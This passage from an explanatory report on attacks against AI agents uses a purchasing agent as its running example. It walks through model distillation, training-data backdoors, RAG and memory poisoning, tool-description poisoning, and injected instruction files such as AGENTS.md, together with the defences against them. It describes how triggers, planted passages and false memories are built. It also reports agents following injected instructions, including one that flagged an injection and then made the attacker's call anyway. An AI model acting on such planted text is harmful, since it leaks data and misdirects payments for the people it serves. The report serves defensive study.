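The US government made much broader accusations that same month in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) on industrial-scale distillation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

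At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. The error is a reason not to treat the advisory's lists of copied models as exact, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

### What the defences cost honest users

Since single accounts look ordinary, providers look for patterns shared by many accounts. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek campaign partly through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also exchanges technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, because a campaign may use several companies' services at once. This kind of detection reduces privacy, because catching one attacker behind many identities means pooling the queries of all users, as Carlini and colleagues had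 already warned. Bans can also affect people who buy access through a reseller but are not distilling.

Identity checks make each new account harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most often. Students, researchers and small firms therefore face more paperwork. The checks also do little to stop genuine subscribers from sharing accounts, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the accused companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

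Providers have put most of their recent effort into withholding the reasoning, which makes each answer less useful to a distiller. On several of its newer models, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit the messages, tools or instructions around a piece of reasoning partway through a conversation, and on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the rule covers every account. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. For example, if the purchasing agent's framework deletes old emails from a long conversation to save money, its developers may have to rewrite the code that does this. OpenAI instead drops the later reasoning when someone changes an earlier message. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and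 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong. If the manufacturer's agent sent a payment to the wrong account, the log would show which tools it called and in what order, but the reasoning might show whether it relied on the email or on the note in memory. Reasoning isn't a fully reliable record either, as O'Shei concedes, but hiding it leaves investigators with less evidence.

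Anthropic also runs classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning. They reportedly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests by mistake, and since 24 September 2026 the company has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate. At an error rate just under 0.1%, a customer who sends a million legitimate requests could pay for almost a thousand refusals.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that a student model trained on them learns less. These changes are harder to notice than a refusal. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that the leading methods of this kind also made the original model significantly worse. The paper criticised watermarks too, which are hidden patterns that a student picks up from the teacher's text, because false alarms let a thief plausibly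 deny the copying.

Altered answers are the worst of these defences for a company that runs agents. If a provider mistook the manufacturer for a distiller, the purchasing agent might compare quotes a little less well every day without showing an error. Distillers are better placed to notice because, according to the agencies, they test the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. In June 2026 Anthropic had to retreat from some hidden safeguards in Fable 5 and apologised for building them. The developer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced its statement: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

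In October 2026, Anthropic reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers extract by around 90 to 99%, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It doesn't measure how many ordinary answers distillers collected or how good their models became, and Anthropic can presumably count only the extraction it detects. A student model that learned from summaries still scored 71.8%, so denying distillers the full reasoning removes only part of the benefit.

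A provider that doesn't block distillers keeps them as customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning them away, and it warns that they will move to less protected models unless other providers also act.

### Where legitimate distillation ends

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on 9 September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's account, but the article includes no reply.

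The accusers agree that the technique itself is legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools for customers to do the same. SCSP's test is authorisation, and it objects to systematic extraction that relies on deception or on getting around access controls. This test works well for fake accounts, but it is less helpful for deciding how much copying took place, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so even routine use there breaks its rules. For instance, the NSA, CISA and FBI say in their account of MiniMax that its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and revise their own software, which may be unauthorised but isn't distillation.

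Sources also disagree about how much the accused companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in an AI newsletter, argues that most distillation is fairly benign, such as using a model to clean up existing data. It accepts that copying can bring massive gains in a skill that a company has no process of its own for training. SCSP shares the agencies' concern but acknowledges that Chinese companies have made real engineering progress, and that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of that progress from those of distillation. The evidence for large-scale extraction is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that these companies' models depend on it.

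### What a copy offers someone who attacks agents

For the fraudster, the main benefit of a copy is privacy. They can try thousands of false invoices and emails on it without fees, limits or a provider watching. They can also compute gradients on the copy, which a commercial account doesn't allow, and use them to optimise an altered scan.

It is much less certain that the scan would then fool the original, because adversarial examples transfer best between models that share components. Stolen weight files would give the fraudster the original itself, but a distilled student only learns to give similar answers. It may have a different architecture, and it doesn't inherit the teacher's image-processing component. Plain-language injections probably transfer better, since they exploit a tendency to follow instructions, which most models share. The stolen output layer alone would add little. Carlini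 and colleagues thought it might improve other attacks but didn't test any.

Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If so, a fraudster could use the copy to write attacks as well as test them. Anyone can already do much of this by downloading an open-weight model.

The same weakness matters to companies that build agents on such models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. SCSP cites general ability scores of 158 for Kimi K3 and 163 for Fable 5, but Kimi K3 did poorly in Kurakin and colleagues' injection tests. Distillation may have little to do with this poor result, since Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did no better, although the result would fit a model that had copied its teacher's skills without its cautious behavior.

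## Poisoned training data, model files, retrieval stores and memory

An attacker can poison the manufacturer's agent by planting false or malicious content in the model's training data, the document store the agent searches, or the agent's memory. Unlike stealing a copy of the foundation model, poisoning changes what the agent relies on.

Planted content lasts longest in the model. A company can delete a bad document or memory note once it has identified it, but nobody can delete a single training example from a finished model, because training spreads the example's effect over billions of weights. Chu sorts attacks by duration as well as by layer, and in April 2026 found no benchmark for attacks that persist between sessions. Researchers have since started to build such benchmarks for attacks on memory.

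### How a trigger gets into the weights

A backdoor is hidden model behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant one, an attacker can publish web pages in which a rare phrase always comes before the kind of text they want the model to produce, and hope that a developer collects the pages as training data.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's total error in predicting the next token. If t is the trigger and g is the text the attacker wants after it, the total has two parts:

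Σ over clean text of −log p(next token | earlier text) + Σ over poisoned text of −log p(g | earlier text, t)

The second sum falls when the model gives g a high probability after t. Clean documents almost never contain t, so this barely raises the first sum. More clean documents add terms to the first sum but almost no examples of t followed by normal text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Earlier experiments had usually let the attacker poison a fixed percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text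 as the smallest. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed for a harmless behaviour, in which the model would write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Smaller experiments with other behaviours showed the same pattern. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

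The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues didn't try to make a model change one supplier's account number, for example, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also didn't put their pretrained models through realistic safety training.

### Why later training may leave the trigger in place

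Safety training mainly changes how a model responds to the kinds of input in the training examples, so examples without the trigger don't directly teach it a better response to the trigger. The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect, because the same weights serve many purposes. Souly and colleagues trained one model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

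Earlier evidence on whether safety training removes backdoors is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived two common forms of safety training, but they only tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they had not planted them during pretraining. It is therefore reasonable to assume that safety training might fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it always fails.

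Data filtering is meant to remove poisoned documents before training. It would easily catch pages of random tokens, but 250 well-written pages on a topic such as ball bearings would be harder to spot. A filter that looks for the unwanted behaviour can also miss a backdoor. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), cited by Souly and colleagues, taught a model to give particular responses that never appeared in its training data.

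Backdoor scanning examines the finished model, either by searching for inputs that suddenly change its output or by looking for unusual internal activity. A scanner can't try every possible string of tokens, and it needs some criterion for bad behaviour. A wrong account number in the right format, for example, is harder to detect than gibberish. A clean result rules out only the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can recognise.

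### Model files that run code

Suppose the manufacturer downloads an open model fine-tuned to read invoices. If its weights contain a backdoor, nothing happens until the agent reads the trigger, and the attacker can then act only through the agent's tools. A malicious model file can do harm much earlier, because some formats let a file run code as soon as a program loads it, with all the access that program has.

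The best-known example is pickle, a standard Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading an untrusted file can amount to running an untrusted program. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Some model packages also include separate scripts, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. Datasets need similar care. An intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, began with a dataset.

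The manufacturer can accept only formats that hold data, refuse the scripts and open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. These precautions don't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of ordinary numbers, which safetensors stores like any others. Malware scanners look for suspicious code, so they won't detect the backdoor either.

### Planting a passage in a document store

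An attacker who can add a document to the purchasing agent's store of quotes and contracts can influence the agent without changing the model. The agent uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input.

To make the store searchable, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too, and a nearest-neighbour search returns the k passages with the closest vectors. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

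cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. An employee asks which bank account a supplier uses, and the question becomes the vector q = (0.6, 0.8). Every vector here has length 1, so the similarity between two vectors is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

| Passage in the store | Vector | Similarity to the question |
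|---|---|---|
| Planted letter about a new account | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Genuine invoice | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 + 0.77 = 0.94 |
| Delivery terms | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.58 + 0.22 = 0.80 |
| Lubricant catalogue | (1, 0) | 0.60 + 0 = 0.60 |

If the retriever returns the two most similar passages (k = 2), the model receives both the planted letter and the genuine invoice. The retriever ranks passages by how closely their subject matches the query, so a false letter about the account can rank as high as a true one.

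*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. The search has to return the passage for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the passage has to make the model give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The letter in the example meets the retrieval condition, but the attack still fails if the model relies on the invoice instead. A letter with a similarity of 0.79 would fail however persuasive it was, because the search would not return it.

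Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in a database of about 2.7 million texts. On one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attacker could neither see the database nor query the model. The size of the database gave little protection because a planted passage competes only with the few texts closest to the question.

### What retrieval filters miss

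Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and picks the best ones. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that rerankers also work as a defence, even when their training included no attacks. In one setup, the reranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8% and another attack's from 85.8% to 3.0%. The team then designed a stronger attack to account for the reranker, and it remained effective with a single planted document.

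Other defences try to detect poisoned passages, but their published results may overstate how well they work. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt a filter called RAGuard and tested it on PoisonedRAG's passages, each of which contains the target question word for word. When they removed only the copied question, the search still returned 93% of the passages, but the share that the filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. The filter had relied heavily on the copied question, which an attacker can leave out. At least eight of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed also used passages that copy the target question.

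Twelve of the 21 also gave no false-positive rate, the share of honest documents that a filter blocks. A filter that looks for contradictions between documents blocked 42% of the honest ones in Kumar and Sahaym's tests. At the manufacturer, such a filter could block a supplier's honest notice of a new bank account, because the notice contradicts every earlier invoice.

Source labels are more useful here. If the store records where each document came from, the software can rank a signed contract above an attachment from an unknown sender. But the labels don't show whether a document from a genuine source is false, as when a fraudster sends a letter from a supplier's hacked mailbox.

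### How false content passes through memory

Memory differs from a document store because the agent's own software decides what to save. An attacker therefore doesn't need write access, because the agent may save the attacker's text itself. A marketplace skill might also write to memory directly.

The attack succeeds only if the false account number from the fraudster's email gets through four stages. The memory software must save the number (**write**) and keep it when merging or summarising notes (**storage**). It must then retrieve the note for a later order (**recall**), and the model must use the number in a payment (**action**).

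In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user can plant malicious records in an agent's memory just by sending it requests. They tested the attack, called MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), on agents for medical records, shopping and exam questions. In the medical test, the attacker's requests led the agent to reason as though one patient's records were stored under another patient's number. The agent saved this reasoning as an example for later tasks. When another user asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved the example and looked up the wrong person. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a malicious record, and 76.8% of the victims' later requests triggered the intended reasoning.

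These figures assume that all users share one memory, which started either empty or with four honest records. Regular users' requests added honest records during the test, but none about the patient or product under attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of these unrelated requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset but stayed above 80% on the other medical dataset and in the shopping test.

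Honest records about the same subject seem to give much better protection. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack with six honest records already in memory, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with a small Llama model. They tested only one pair of patients, and their software matched records by spelling rather than meaning, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other agents. Some drop is plausible, though, because honest records compete with poisoned ones for places in the search results. The purchasing agent would then be most exposed with a new supplier, about which it has few notes.

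### Memory attacks under more realistic conditions

In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra object that earlier memory attacks needed access to either the memory or the agent. They add that another attack worked only after the agent had stored the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could plant false memories in an assistant solely by altering a document that a user later shared with it. When the false memory concerned the user's preferences or the assistant's manner, GPT-5.5 saved it in 99.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the memory was meant to change what an agent does, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%.

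The software retrieved 94% to 98% of false memories about actions when the later task was on a related subject, and 13% to 18% when it wasn't. Once a model had such a memory in view during a related task, it acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. Across all stages, the attack succeeded on 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. The team also tried 25 attacks on the live versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. Because the team chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, these results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

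*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with longer histories. It planted malicious text in a single tool result and followed it through later sessions in five memory systems, all running on GPT-5.6-Luna. Its most demanding test first filled each memory with about 50 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Runs in which it saved the planted content | Later tasks in which it recalled the content | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such action |
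|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Four of the systems almost always saved the planted content, and most of the protection came later, when legitimate memories displaced it from the search results. The agent with Memora acted on it in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45.2% of the runs. The second figure matters more when an attack needs to succeed only once, as with a fraudulent €19,000 payment. Letta's rate of zero is encouraging, but it rose to around 15% of later tasks without the 50 earlier conversations.

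### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses are already trying to influence assistants' memories for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation. The companies typically hid the prompt behind a button offering to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

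Every case involved a real business, including one security vendor. Ready-made tools for building such buttons are freely available. Microsoft counted attempts, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. An employee at the manufacturer might click such a button on a bearing maker's blog, and months later the assistant might favour that company when comparing suppliers. This would be hard to notice, since the company could be a good supplier.

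### Controls on memory

Marking outside content as untrusted can stop an agent from saving it, but how well this works depends on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues compared such labels with carefully tuned instructions not to save memories from documents. The table shows how often an agent still saved a false memory about actions. In the last two columns, the attacker had adapted the attack to the defence.

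| Model | No defence | Labels on outside content | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 59.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 22.0% | 4.0% |

A company would have to test its own combination of model and defence. Labels also offer no obvious protection against the buttons Microsoft found, because the hidden request arrives as the user's own message.

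Write permissions limit who can add to memory and what they can add. Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA unless the attacker took over an account. Permissions can't stop an authorised person from making a dishonest request, and attempts to detect such requests by their content have had mixed results. Dong and colleagues wrote a detection prompt that caught 131 of 135 malicious requests on one medical dataset but none of the 135 in shopping. A more general prompt caught 53 of the shopping requests, but also flagged 34 of 50 honest medical ones. The manufacturer can protect bank details more simply by keeping them out of the agent's memory and having the payment system read them from a supplier register that only authorised staff can change.

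Expiry deletes or discounts old notes, which limits how long a planted one can do harm. Dong and colleagues point out that it can't stop an attacker who plants a note just before the victim's request. Expiry also removes legitimate notes, which help keep planted ones out of the search results.

Rollback restores the memory to an earlier state, or deletes a bad entry and everything that came from it. Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and remove any they don't recognise, but deleting one entry may not be enough. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues found that agents copied planted content into new notes as they worked. With the more effective attacks, 37% to 63% of later tasks that recalled planted content recalled at least one copy, depending on the memory system. The manufacturer would therefore need to record which notes led to which others, and to know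 when the first bad one arrived. Even a complete rollback wouldn't reverse a payment the agent had already sent.

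## How agents are hijacked through frameworks and tools

An agent's framework executes the tool calls that the model outputs. An attacker can therefore hijack the agent by changing the model's input to influence those calls, or by exploiting a vulnerability in the software that executes them.

### The agent loop

The framework ran a loop to handle the order for ball bearings. Each time the model proposed a tool call, the framework ran it and added the result to the context, which is all the text the model reads.

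Let C₁ be the context at the start, M the model and T the software that runs the tools. Step t of the loop is then:

aₜ = M(Cₜ), rₜ = T(aₜ), Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + aₜ + rₜ

Here aₜ is the model's output and rₜ is the tool's result. The plus signs mean that the framework appends one text to another.

In the ball bearings example, r₁ is the emails that the first mailbox search found. Because C₂ and the contexts after it include r₁, one sentence in a supplier's email can influence every later call, including the payment.

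The agent loses the separation between instructions and data at the plus signs. Web programmers once had a similar problem with databases, where text typed into a form could run as a command. They solved it by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model can't receive them separately because it reads a single sequence of tokens. Frameworks put markers around each part to show who wrote it, but the model learned what the markers mean from training examples, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

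Attackers can hijack an agent through the content that tools return (r), the descriptions and files that the framework loads as guidance (C₁), or a flaw in the software itself (T).

### Instructions in what tools return

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sent an employee an email that read like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. It followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into a web address in its answer, and the employee's program contacted that address without the employee clicking on anything.

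The attack crossed two trust boundaries. An outsider's text entered the same context as confidential files, and the employee's program then treated Copilot's answer as safe to display. Microsoft had filters at both points, but the attack got past them. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but the display software made the connection instead. Removing an agent's dangerous tools therefore isn't enough if other software acts on its output.

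Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from a production AI system, though this case was a demonstration.

Microsoft's patches reportedly let companies stop Copilot from using outside emails in certain contexts. That restores the first boundary, but it would not work for the purchasing agent, which has to read suppliers' emails.

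Untrusted text can also arrive through a tool that looks internal. Sentry collects error reports from running software, and developers can let coding agents read them. The security firm Tenet planted fake reports with a suggested fix that told the agent to run a package from the internet. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. By 17 June 2026, Tenet had identified 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry addresses, though that figure counts possible targets, not successful attacks.

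### Tool descriptions as a way in

An MCP server gives the framework a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters for each tool it offers. The model needs this text to choose the right tool, so the framework puts it in C₁. In tool poisoning, the attacker writes instructions into the description. The description of a currency converter, for example, could contain a false rule about payments. The purchasing agent might follow that rule when it pays a supplier, even if it never calls the converter.

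Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *MCPTox*, using the tools of 45 real MCP servers. They added a poisoned tool to the agent's tool list, gave the agent a harmless request, and counted the attack as successful if the agent called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases.

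Attacks that changed only a parameter, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded most often, at 46.7%, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for two kinds of attack that made the agent call an unrelated tool. At the manufacturer, a changed parameter could send the right amount to the wrong account, and the payment would look normal in the log.

Wang and colleagues also moved injections written for tool results into tool descriptions. These succeeded 0.1% of the time on a model where MCPTox's own attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the latest text the model has read, while a description is one entry in a long list. A model that passes a test of injections in emails could therefore still be vulnerable to poisoned descriptions.

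Every description passes through the framework, which could check it first. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) looked for such checks in 11 frameworks and found none. It then tested 45 attacks on 18 models through each framework, and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. The attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of these 12 set-ups, including the one without a framework. The rate was lower with Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks.

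Four vendors received five disclosures of the problem and rejected all five. The Haystack framework explicitly makes application developers responsible for checking outside input. So in practice, the manufacturer has to check tool descriptions itself.

### Files that coding agents obey

Coding agents also load guidance from the folder they work in. The purchasing agent doesn't write software, but the staff who maintain it may well use a coding agent.

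*Beyond source code*, by the Google researchers Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (May 2026), sorts the files that coding agents trust into four groups: files that run commands, files that instruct the agent, files that connect it to tools and services, and extensions that add outside code to the editor. One example is a settings file that redirected Claude Code's traffic from Anthropic to an unknown company's server. The agent would have seemed to work normally while sending its prompts and source code to that company.

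Antivirus software often misses these files because they contain valid settings or plain English. The researchers recommend reviewing them as carefully as code and using Google's own AI-based scanner to do it, though careful review doesn't require buying the scanner.

Attackers can also hide instructions to agents in a project's README file, which explains how to install the project. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which such instructions led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases.

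In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file planted in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer that told an agent to install a malicious package. The file was named AGENTS.md, the standard name for project instructions that coding agents read. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, says it stopped the agent before any code ran.

An attacker's web page can automatically save an AGENTS.md file to a user's Downloads folder, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads that file if it starts there. In Forever's tests on Codex, the attacker's file worked in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed Codex's settings for the whole computer, so the effect would have continued in other folders. Forever wrote a different file for Claude Code, which leaked a login token in about half of the tests. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) rightly reports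 the two results separately, since they come from different attacks.

The file can arrive without a click, but someone still has to start an agent in the Downloads folder, so Forever's claim that the victim doesn't have to click anything is true only of the file's arrival. David adds that Chrome, Edge and Firefox show a notification when they save a file, that Brave asks first, and that nobody knows how the file reached this customer. Forever also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because their agents follow such files by design, but an agent could ask its user before trusting an instruction file in a new folder.

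### Flaws in the software around the model

A model that ignored every injected instruction would still depend on the code around it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an MCP server is ordinary software with ordinary flaws, such as command injection. A program with this flaw pastes text from elsewhere into an operating-system command, and the system runs part of that text as a command.

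Suppose the script in the quote-comparison skill builds a command from a file name that the model supplies. If the model copied that name from an email attachment, an outsider has influenced a command on the company's server. The model worked as intended, since copying the name was its task. Programmers have long known that the script should pass the name separately from the command and reject names in an unexpected format.

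CVE-2025-6514 is a 2025 vulnerability in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to MCP servers on other machines. *MCPSecBench* (2025) used it to show that a malicious server could run any operating-system command on the computer that connected to it. Users could protect themselves by replacing the vulnerable version of mcp-remote, but changing the model wouldn't have helped, since the flaw didn't involve it. It isn't the only such vulnerability, as Shaikh and Montaruli cite a security company's list of 14 catalogued in MCP software.

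### Success rates against current models

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran tests that allow a broad comparison of recent models. They tried each attack once on each model in each framework, and the attacker couldn't adapt the text after a failure. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
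| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 of 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 of 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

The framework dispatched the attacker's call in nearly all the successful attacks. The planted secret reached the researchers' server in only 12.1% of them, but about half of the successful attacks involved dummy tools that recorded the call without sending anything.

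These figures depend heavily on the test. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but 3.6% of the time here. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway, so a warning in an agent's log doesn't prove that the agent resisted.

A low rate for one attempt can still mean a high risk over many. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

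1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 33%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that ignores a text once will probably ignore it again, but a real attacker also learns from failures. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, which allowed repeated, adaptive attempts, attacks succeeded more often as the number of tries rose, even against Gemini 4 Argon.

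### Training, classifiers and confirmation

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. Each training example contains conflicting instructions, such as a user's request and a contrary line in a tool result, and training raises the probability of the response that follows the higher-ranked source. Tool descriptions are harder to handle than emails because the model has to follow parts of them, such as the date format a tool expects, so it can't learn to treat the whole description as data.

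A classifier is a separate model that checks text before it enters the context, or a proposed call before the framework runs it. It gives each item a score, and the framework blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Simple pattern matching has the same problem. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, which looked for suspicious patterns in tool descriptions, rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Classifiers also face adaptive attackers, who defeated most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. A January 2026 review of 78 studies, cited in eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, came to a similar conclusion.

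User confirmation makes the framework pause before a risky tool call and ask a person to approve it. For a supplier payment, the approval screen should take the account number from the call itself, because a summary written by the model may repeat the attacker's explanation. It should also show the account number on file for that supplier, since few employees would recognise a wrong one.

Someone also has to decide in advance which calls are risky. EchoLeak would probably not have triggered a request for approval, because loading part of an answer doesn't look like an action. Requiring approval can also make agents less useful. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a system of limits on agents' actions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's usefulness on AgentDojo's simulated jobs by 8.6 percentage points, even though the test simulated human approval.

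### CaMeL and the ball bearings

Some designs prevent untrusted text from choosing actions, whatever the model makes of it. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper on several of them, all of which deliberately give up the ability to solve arbitrary tasks. The most detailed example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code one line at a time. For the ball bearings, it would work like this:

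1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find recent quotes, extract the prices and delivery dates, pick the cheapest quote that meets the deadline, look up the supplier's account, create the order and schedule the deposit.
2. The interpreter runs the mailbox search and stores the emails where the privileged model can't read them.
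3. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns a supplier, a price and a date for each quote. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can make it return false values but can't make it act.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin. Anything calculated from a labelled value inherits the label, so a total based on a price from an email also counts as coming from that email.
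5. Before each call, a policy checks the tool and the labels on its arguments. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that return permission or refusal, with a reason. The manufacturer's policy could allow a payment only if the account number came from the supplier register. If the number came from an email, the interpreter could block the payment or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user.

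Tool results no longer enter the privileged model's context when it chooses its calls. The fraudster's email can't add a payment, because the program fixed the possible calls before the interpreter fetched the email. It can't redirect a payment either, as long as the policy covers the account number.

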